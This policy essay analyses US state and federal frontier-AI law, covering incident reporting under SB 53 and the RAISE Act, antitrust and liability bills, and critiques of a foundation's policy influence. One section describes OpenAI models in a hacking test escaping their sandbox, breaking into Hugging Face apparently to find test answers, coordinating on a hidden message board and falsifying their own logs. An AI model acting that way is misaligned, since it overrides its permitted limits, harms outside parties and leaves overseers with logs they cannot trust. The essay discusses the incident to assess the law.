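Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest model. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours of discovering the theft if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the developer doesn't have to report the theft if it hasn't caused death or injury.

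If the thieves use the model to attack a hospital in September and patients are injured, the theft becomes reportable. Once the developer learns of the injuries, it has 72 hours to tell New York's office and 15 days to tell California's. By then the thieves have had the model for six months. Idea 5 was meant to prevent such thefts. A regulator who learned of this one in March could at least have warned other developers and likely targets.

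The 24-hour rule doesn't fill the gap. It applies to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent danger, and a theft that has not yet led to an injury isn't a critical safety incident. Apart from the clause on deceptive models, the rule helps only when an incident has already done serious harm and threatens to do more.

In the summer of 2026, models escaped during an OpenAI test of how well they could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. According to KQED, the models were in an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000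 automated actions and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right on three of the four definitions, since the hack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes major property damage in its summary of the loss-of-control clause, but the enacted clause counts only death and bodily injury.

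The fourth definition, on deception, is less clear. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit *deception of the developer*, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The exclusion therefore does not cover OpenAI's evaluation, though KQED reports that it does. In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local's summary, about 1,200 AI agents found a hidden message board inside OpenAI's systems, some 700 joined the attack, and agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying logs looks much like an attempt to subvert monitoring. The state could still argue that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, though that would be surprising, since hundreds of agents attacked a company without anyone's instruction.

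Wiener's claim about SB 1047 is probably correct. Under that bill, a safety incident included autonomous behavior that no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but not to leave the test or attack an outside company. Under SB 1047, it would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general, starting no later than when it connected the attack to its own test. New York's law, had it been in force, would have given the same result as California's enacted law, since a shorter deadline makes no difference if the event doesn't count as an incident.

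### The first year of enforcement

The public does not yet know how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are confidential and the first yearly summary is not due before January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

The public learned about AI incidents in 2026 mostly from companies, their victims and journalists. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists incidents involving models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or an earlier one in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face hack but limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities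 in May. They also agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or its response. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had a legal right to the unredacted records needed for the audit.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

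In November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, quotes the accusation that OpenAI made agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. SB 53 is an awkward basis for such a claim because it imposes no general duty to have adequate safeguards. A case under it would have to show that OpenAI broke its own published framework, misled the public or failed to file something. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a "large" developer, earns that much in about 18 hours.

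### Attempts to override the states

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, it relied on threats of Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration would have to persuade a court that federal law or the Constitution forbids the law, or make the state give way. New York did not give way, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. In Congress, the three-year override in the Obernolte–Trahan draft never became law.

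Both legislatures prepared for a federal system by letting developers follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's, once state officials have designated the federal standard as at least as strict. New York would still get a copy of each report.

### The comparison with aviation

Muehlhauser's model for idea 10 was aviation, where regulators learn from close calls as well as crashes. Crashes are rare, so most of the useful information comes from less serious incidents. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential accounts of their mistakes to a NASA program that removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalize people for unintentional violations that they report this way.

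California and New York made incident reports confidential, but apart from the clause on deceptive models, they did not require developers to report close calls. Under similar rules, an airline regulator would hear about an engine failure only if passengers were hurt. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, and a broader definition could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the incidents that became public in 2026 were few enough for journalists to list. Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a critical first step and say California needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

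The states also left out the protection for people who report incidents. Neither law shields a company from a lawsuit over an incident it discloses, and New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general. Companies' lawyers therefore have good reason to read the definition of an incident as narrowly as they can. Full immunity would be hard to defend, since a pilot who admits misreading an altimeter is in a very different position from a company whose models have broken into someone else's servers. Legislators could instead protect reports of close calls that harmed no one outside the company, and leave companies liable for other incidents.

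## Research funding, antitrust and liability

Four of Muehlhauser's ideas could work without a regulator for frontier models. Congress could fund research on AI safety (idea 7) and on defensive information security (idea 8). It could also exempt companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety (idea 9) and define when they are liable for harm their models cause (idea 11). Senators from both parties have jointly sponsored bills on antitrust and on liability, and a free-market think tank has asked for the antitrust exemption.

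### Research that narrows the gap, and research that widens it

Muehlhauser warned that loosely specified funding could widen the gap between capabilities and control, but he gave no examples. One possible example is training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably, which counts as alignment research but also makes the chatbot a better product. Another is a test of whether a model can work for days without supervision, which helps a regulator judge the danger but also gives developers a score to improve. A project can therefore achieve its goals and still do net harm if it adds more to capabilities than to control. Funders who ask only for "trustworthy AI" will also get many proposals to make systems more accurate, because many researchers work on that anyway.

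Muehlhauser linked to "one possible model" for better-specified funding without naming it. The most likely candidate is a program of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities, though the post's wording doesn't settle the question. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), came out on February 27, 2023, seven weeks before the list, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners.

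The NSF told applicants that safety takes more than accuracy, efficiency and scalability, which companies already have commercial reasons to improve. It wanted systems that withstand extreme events, and ways to monitor them for unsafe behavior. These terms rule out a proposal whose only result would be a more accurate model, but they don't fully separate safety research from research that improves performance. One of the projects that ExecutiveGov lists uses distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the range of outcomes an action might have, not only the average. This can help it avoid an action that usually works but occasionally ends in disaster. Researchers had earlier used the same technique to get higher scores in video games.

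The NSF announced awards totaling $10.9 million for 11 projects. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the agency for the program. If all of that went into these awards, the foundation supplied about 46 percent of the money. The share may have been lower, since the NSF had a second deadline in January 2024 and could have kept some of the grant for later projects. The government funded research of the kind Muehlhauser wanted, but the program was older than his list, and a private donor paid for much of it. The awards would cover only a few percent of the cost of developing one leading model. The NSF has since archived the call for proposals.

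A newer program, a forum called AI Forge, may be larger. Granted AI, a service for grant applicants, reported that the NSF and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned to open it in summer 2026. The agencies expected to make several grants a year, of about $750,000 to $3 million each, for research on subjects including interpretability and the control of AI systems. Only universities would be eligible. Recipients would have to share their results openly, so every developer could adopt a good safety method, but a method that turned out to make models more capable would spread just as fast.

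Muehlhauser was less particular about idea 8, and the NSF's grants for the security of open-source software meet his loose standard. One supports HDF5, a file format for large scientific data sets that some AI software also uses to store model weights. Another pays Indiana University to use AI in managing vulnerabilities in open-source cloud software. Neither grant is aimed at frontier developers, but those developers also need ordinary software to be secure, since the escape of OpenAI's models in 2026 began with a flaw in it.

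### Which agreements are legally risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' justification, including agreements to fix prices or limit output.

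A joint decision by AI labs to delay a model looks a lot like a limit on output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, doubts that concern for safety would protect it under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

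At least one precedent is partly favorable to AI companies. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) for the rule against output limits, but the Court applied the rule of reason in that case because a sports league can't exist unless its teams cooperate. AI companies would struggle to make the same argument, since each can build models alone.

A lab that pauses alone achieves little, however. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, asked all AI labs to pause for six months, and none did. Felstead thinks no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

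The antitrust risk of a joint pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The scheme carries little legal risk if each company decides for itself, because section 1 requires an agreement. The risk grows if they all sign contracts with the same auditor, whose results trigger the pauses, and it is greatest if they sign a contract with each other. The promises, inspections and penalties that would make a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove the agreement.

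Exchanging information carries less antitrust risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information on cyber threats without antitrust liability, and Roll Call reports that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have extended it through fiscal 2035. But the 2015 law would hardly cover a warning that a new model can help design a pathogen.

These doubts may already affect what companies do. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation, but only of models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics relays a suggestion that antitrust concerns may limit work on unreleased models, though companies also have a competitive reason not to show those to rivals. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason that cooperation is so rare. A company that loses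 a private antitrust suit can owe three times the damages, so a cautious lawyer may refuse permission even for a project that a court would probably allow.

### Requests for clearer rules, and a bill

Alstott included a safe harbor in his 2023 recommendations to the Senate. Anthropic has said that clarity on antitrust "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, could provide some of that clarity by issuing guidance.

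The Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission's guidelines of 2000, since withdrawn, presumed that a collaboration judged under the rule of reason was lawful if the participants together held no more than 20 percent of the market. The technology think tank ITIF defends that presumption in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). But the presumption would do little for frontier AI, where a few companies dominate and any useful agreement would include several of them.

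In February 2026 the two agencies asked for public comments on new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, was more cautious, warning companies in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) against unlawful information sharing and collaboration. Even friendly guidance couldn't stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

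In July 2026 U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information and help each other with risks such as stolen models, weapons development, loss of control and AI that improves itself. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI. They would not need the Justice Department's approval for such an agreement, but they would first have to tell the department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

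| Conduct | Current law | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of a cyber threat | Exempt under the 2015 act while it remains in force | Exempt if it concerns a listed risk |
| Sharing test results on a model's ability to help make weapons | No clear exemption | Exempt |
| Pausing alone | Little risk | No exemption needed |
| Pausing when a shared auditor's test fails | Uncertain | Exempt after notice |
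| Signing an agreement to delay a model | May be illegal *per se* | Exempt after notice |
| Fixing prices | Illegal *per se* | Still illegal |

The senators included several limits to keep the exemption narrow, as Muehlhauser had wanted. Safety must be the "exclusive purpose", and at most an insubstantial part of the conduct may serve any other. Companies that are sued must prove that they met this test and acted in good faith. The attorney general could still get an injunction by showing that an agreement would probably increase the overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer catch up.

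The burden of proof is likely to bother company lawyers. A pause saves the cost of training and keeps the current model on sale longer, and a plaintiff would say that this was the real purpose. The companies could rebut this only after being sued. However, the bill uses the 2015 act's definition of antitrust law, which includes consistent state laws, so it offers some protection against state attorneys general. The notices would be secret, and the public might never learn that companies had agreed to hold back a product. The bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

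The question became more pressing in 2026 as companies discussed slowing down together. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), cites a longstanding promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence first. By June 2026 Anthropic was saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Hashim and colleagues report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called at the end of November for standards to keep people in control of AI.

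An agreement among companies on standards that limited what they could build would raise the same antitrust problem as a pause. Felstead would prefer that Congress impose the limits, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. The SAFE AI draft would do this by letting a federal agency limit the growth of capabilities.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Liability law determines who bears a loss. For example, a warehouse company might use an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, to reduce its electricity bill. The warehouse shares a control system with a fishmonger next door. Without anyone asking it to, the agent switches off the fishmonger's freezers for a weekend, and $2 million of fish spoils. The fishmonger has no contract with the agent's developer.

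Under negligence, the fishmonger has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the loss. A rough test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Say the developer skipped a $300,000 test that would have caught the fault. If the chance of such an accident was 20 percent, the expected loss was

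0.2 × $2,000,000 = $400,000,

and skipping the test was careless. At 10 percent the expected loss was only $200,000, so the fishmonger would probably lose the case against the developer. A separate claim against the warehouse company, for leaving the agent unsupervised, might still succeed.

Under strict liability the developer pays in both cases, however careful it was. Courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. The rule wouldn't change the developer's decision in this example, because at 10 percent it would still be cheaper to risk paying for the fish than to buy the test. The two rules differ more when a court can't easily find out what precautions were available. In a model product liability bill for state legislatures, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that frontier developers have "functionally exclusive access" to design choices, training data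 and test results. If the fishmonger has to prove carelessness and can't, a careless developer pays nothing, and so has less reason to be careful.

Product liability lies somewhere in between. A manufacturer has to pay if its product was badly made, badly designed or sold without adequate warnings. The fishmonger could argue that the agent should have asked for confirmation before touching equipment outside its task. That argument works only if the court accepts software as a product, and the institute complains that courts have ruled inconsistently on this. In many states the fishmonger would also have to show that a safer design was practical, which brings back much of the argument about cost.

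If the agent had instead blocked the fishmonger's orders for a week and damaged nothing, many courts would refuse compensation under negligence or product liability, because both generally exclude purely financial losses. Muehlhauser wanted the law to be clear about financial as well as physical harms, but compensating the fishmonger in those courts would require changing the law, not just clarifying it.

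### The liability bills of 2025 and 2026

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. It would end the argument about software by classifying AI systems as products. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for holding a developer liable: lack of reasonable care in design, inadequate instructions or warnings, breach of an express warranty (a specific promise about the product), and sale of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product.

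Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue under the act within four years, according to the National Law Review. They could also sue over harm that happened before the act became law, which raises questions of fairness and due process in the publication's view. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the act would restrict unconscionable waivers of liability and override state law only where the two conflict.

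The bill is much broader than idea 11. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines an AI system by what it does, such as making predictions or recommendations, so a two-person company with a recommendation tool could face the same kinds of claims as OpenAI. The sponsors were mainly concerned with chatbots that harm children. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, Durbin says lawsuits would force companies to design with safety in mind. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy.

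The bill would help the fishmonger, but its four grounds for liability fit Muehlhauser's other example poorly, because a developer whose weak security lets a thief steal a model hasn't sold the thief a product.

In 2026 members of Congress proposed more general duties. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 18 would require developers, and the companies that deploy their systems, to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Stone, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230*). By September Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care in a bill that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On October 7 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which deals with harm done by AI agents. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make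 it easier for third parties to sue developers.

When Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced the SAFE AI outline in November, it mentioned civil penalties, which go to the government, but no compensation for victims. The December 2026 draft also addresses AI agents, and would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, a victim might not have to prove that the developer was careless, which would come close to strict liability.

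A developer's liability for an agent's "unintended" actions depends largely on whose intention counts. If a criminal tells an agent to empty someone's bank account, the criminal intends the theft but the developer doesn't. The developer isn't liable if "unintended" means that nobody wanted the action, but if it means only that the developer didn't, the developer is liable for any harm its customers cause with the agent, even on purpose.

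### Suppliers of a general-purpose technology

Cowen objected to idea 11 on principle, without giving an argument. The best argument available is that liability could drive useful models off the market, because most of the benefit of a general-purpose technology goes to people other than its supplier. If each use of a model brought $100 of benefit, of which the developer kept $5, and caused $8 of harm on average, society would gain $92 per use, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $3 and might withdraw the model. It could raise the price, but it couldn't charge people who benefit without being customers, and a developer that gives its weights away has no price to raise. The customer also knows what the task is and can supervise it, which the developer usually can't.

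But somebody has to bear the $8 loss, and the fishmonger never agreed to. The developer may also be the only party able to reduce it. According to the Future of Life Institute, frontier developers routinely use contracts to shift liability onto business customers, so the loss may fall on a warehouse company that had no way to inspect the model. Unlike steel and electricity, which are also general-purpose technologies, an AI agent can log in to a neighbor's control system. As agents choose more of their own steps, their behavior depends more on their training and less on the customer's instructions. This is a good argument for making developers pay for harm that nobody asked for, but a much weaker one for making them pay for their customers' crimes.

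The institute goes further for the worst harms. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) proposes that states treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and impose strict liability for catastrophes. Under the proposal, victims could bring class actions, developers could not force them into arbitration, and contracts making others cover a frontier developer's losses would be void (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

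Liability is also least effective at deterring catastrophes. A company worth $5 billion loses no more by causing $500 billion of damage than by causing $5 billion, because it is bankrupt either way. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. But Muehlhauser's main worry was human extinction, after which nobody could sue, so only rules that apply before the harm occurs can help with that risk.

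## The dispute over the foundation's influence on policy

Since October 2023, journalists and a senator have accused Open Philanthropy of steering American AI policy through people it paid. The strict version of the charge is that the foundation got its preferences into law through the staff and institutions it supported. To prove this, a critic has to show that the foundation wanted a particular measure, that it paid people at least partly because they would press for it, that they did so, and that officials would otherwise have acted differently. A looser version, that the money gave one outlook on AI many more advocates in Washington than it would have had, is much easier to support, and the foundation's own leaders come close to agreeing with it.

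### The Horizon fellows

Much of the criticism concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that finds people trained in AI or biotechnology, prepares them for Washington, and pays them while they work in a government office or think tank. Open Philanthropy incubated the program and gave almost $3 million for its first class, in 2022. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped start CSET, the Georgetown center that the foundation also funded. Zwetsloot says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that CSET had found it risky to hire technical people who knew nothing about policy, and that there were few programs to train them.

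Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training and then talk to offices that might take them. If a fellow and an office agree, the fellow works there full time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year.

Relying on a Politico investigation, Lazzaro reported in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) that the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Lazzaro calls them Open Philanthropy's fellows and doesn't mention Horizon, which chose, trained and paid them.

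The strongest hint of the foundation's influence comes from Blumenthal's office. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing AI developers that resembled idea 4 on Muehlhauser's list. But the fellow in Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI, whose chief executive had called for a licensing agency at a public hearing of Blumenthal's subcommittee that May. Lazzaro does not report that the fellow worked on the framework. Even if the fellow did, the idea could have come from the foundation, OpenAI or the hearing.

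Horizon's main defense is that it doesn't control what fellows do. Under its 2026 terms, given in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), the host organization fully directs a fellow's work. Those terms rule out direct control by Horizon, but a fellow who drafts a senator's briefing still has some say over which options the senator sees. On the other hand, hosts choose their fellows. An office that already wants to regulate AI has more use for an AI specialist than one that doesn't, so fellows would probably end up in offices working on AI bills even if they had no effect on those bills.

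By 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about catastrophes from AI. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls", according to a Horizon profile. Another researched such controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security. A third worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. Banks's office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

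All of these examples concern hardware export controls, which Muehlhauser had left off his list, so they are poor evidence that fellows carried the list into government. Posting later as lukeprog, though, Muehlhauser counted the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment among the arguable examples of concrete progress on the worst risks. In July 2026 Banks also cosponsored the bill on antitrust exemptions for safety work, which is close to idea 9. It is unknown whether a Horizon fellow had anything to do with that bill.

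Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was inserting its staffers into Congress, and called this a conflict of interest. His description fits the fellow from OpenAI better than the whole program, because the program was paid for by a foundation and not by any AI company. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for ideology. A source close to the institute said some fellows were skeptical of export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

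Horizon also refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. This protects it from donors' instructions, but it can still become dependent on a donor. A donor who supplies most of the money for training AI specialists can affect what Congress hears about without mentioning a bill. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organization, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the institute would need many sources of funds to last, and it had found some, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

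### Cruz's letters about outside-funded staff

Senator Ted Cruz took up the complaint in July 2024, when he wrote to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. His target was the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and some nonprofits lend their employees to federal agencies while still paying them.

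The White House said that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days of Biden's AI order, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI work. In a letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz guessed that borrowed staff had filled the gap, but he also listed other possible explanations, such as agencies pausing other projects or giving existing employees more work.

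Cruz's complaint about secrecy was better supported. Agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, so neither Congress nor the public can easily count them. Cruz asked for the name of the program behind each assignment, the person's title, office and AI work, and a copy of the written agreement. Anyone trying to find out whether donors were shaping policy would need those records.

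The conclusion of Cruz's letter goes well beyond its evidence. Citing a New York Post article, Cruz wrote that Dustin Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments. He concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside to protect themselves from competition. Moskovitz is a co-founder of Facebook, but the fellows' money came from his philanthropy. His investment in Anthropic would have been a better link to the industry, but the letter doesn't mention it.

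The critics Politico had quoted feared that talk of distant catastrophes would divert Congress from rules that would bind companies now, whereas Cruz feared that the people warning of catastrophe were imposing too many rules. Both thought large companies would gain. Congress has passed neither a general law on frontier models nor the more immediate rules the critics wanted, so its record is weak evidence for either view.

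By December 2024 Cruz was also asking the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he singled out GovAI, a British research group, for lobbying American officials and submitting comments on American policy, and asked whether it should have registered as a foreign agent. This is in tension with the complaint about Moskovitz, because much of GovAI's money came from his American foundation. Cruz's account therefore leaves it unclear whether any agenda GovAI served was foreign.

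### Buchanan and the chip controls

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner reported on government documents it had obtained about one of these assignments. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and now head of RAND, held senior posts in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He used the personnel act to bring in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's program on AI and cybersecurity. Almost all of CSET's funding at the time came from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

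This is good evidence for the looser charge, since a foundation built up a research center, the center's founder joined the White House and hired a colleague from the center, and that colleague worked on a major policy. It is weaker evidence for the strict charge, because although Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan, the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers rather than a donor funded his salary. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

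The newspaper also pointed to Anthropic, which urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep export controls on chips. But the letter came more than two years after the first major controls, so it doesn't show that Buchanan designed them for Anthropic's benefit. The article also says the Trump administration rescinded the rule restricting chip exports. The administration did rescind the January 2025 diffusion rule, but the earlier controls on China remained. The newspaper concedes that Matheny's and Buchanan's ties to CSET don't mean donors were dictating their views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

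### The ties to Anthropic

Moskovitz, the main donor behind a large AI policy program, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. By 2025 his stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million, and he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. For roughly four years, he had personally owned part of a company that the program's policies would regulate.

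Several people in this story were also close to Anthropic:

- Muehlhauser held the unpaid board seat that he disclosed in the list, and owned no shares. The post doesn't mention Moskovitz's investment.
- Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He had also served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him.
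- Matheny was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors. He stepped down in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, two months after RAND had advised on Biden's order.

Muehlhauser later gave up his seat on the board of Anthropic, which announced that he had decided to leave "to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy". The announcement didn't mention a conflict of interest, though one is easy to see. A director has a duty to the company, and a grantmaker who funds work on regulating AI companies may have to support rules that would cost the company money. Karnofsky was more explicit in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. He wrote that he was leaving the foundation's staff partly because his role in its funding decisions had become ambiguous, which was a particular problem given his marriage. He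 kept his seat on the foundation's board, at least for a time.

Did the money affect the policies? An investor who cared only about Anthropic's value would want light rules, or rules that hurt its competitors more than Anthropic. Muehlhauser's list would have made Anthropic get licenses for its models and clusters, submit to outside tests, and pay for some of the harm its models did. Licenses could still have helped Anthropic by protecting established companies from newcomers. By 2026, though, the foundation's position and the company's had visibly diverged. The foundation's leaders had praised the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, while Anthropic was circulating a draft that one critic judged much weaker than the leading House bill.

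That makes a financial motive less likely, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Institutions have rules about such conflicts because outsiders can't see motives. Muehlhauser's disclosure let readers take his board seat into account, but those who read only his post wouldn't have known about the donor's shares. Moskovitz's transfer of the stake ended the problem of personal profit but left a smaller conflict, since a charity that owns $500 million of Anthropic has more to give away if the company does well.

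### The foundation's answers

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff are actively involved in organizations that benefit from its grants, or have close personal ties to them. It argues that these connections give staff useful knowledge as well as creating conflicts, and that the aim is to handle the conflicts openly and fairly. The policy applies to the foundation's team members, but the largest financial interest in this dispute belonged to a donor.

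In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, chief executive Alexander Berger said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said he didn't think his organization had the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as the others involved. But the foundation's tie to Anthropic may soon grow. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for gifts from people who get rich when the two companies go public. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the foundation is openly looking for donors who can give more than $250,000 a year. The foundation told Transformer that it was increasingly working with donors other than Good Ventures.

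More donors would weaken the claim that the foundation serves one billionaire. But if many of them own Anthropic shares, the foundation will depend on people with a stake in how the government treats the company. This could cause trouble quickly, as the case of Redwood Research shows. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and then helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. A suspicious reader could see this as Anthropic's friends investigating its main competitor, though OpenAI itself had brought Redwood in.

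The foundation's staff speak openly about the looser charge. Berger told Smith that philanthropy can build up technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it has supported. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, said that most concrete progress comes from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His critics would agree, but they object that the public can't see the work or vote on who pays for it. Muehlhauser had earlier replied that grantees often disagree with each other and with the foundation. That only partly answers the objection, because people can disagree about licenses and still all want Congress to spend its time on catastrophic risk.

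### Earlier and parallel sources of the ideas

The ideas on Muehlhauser's list did not first appear there, as he said himself. If they had, and had then appeared in the law, the case for influence would be fairly strong. *AI policy ideas*, a reading list for people in the field, includes both his post and a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues that had already recommended outside audits, sharing information about AI incidents, and secure hardware.

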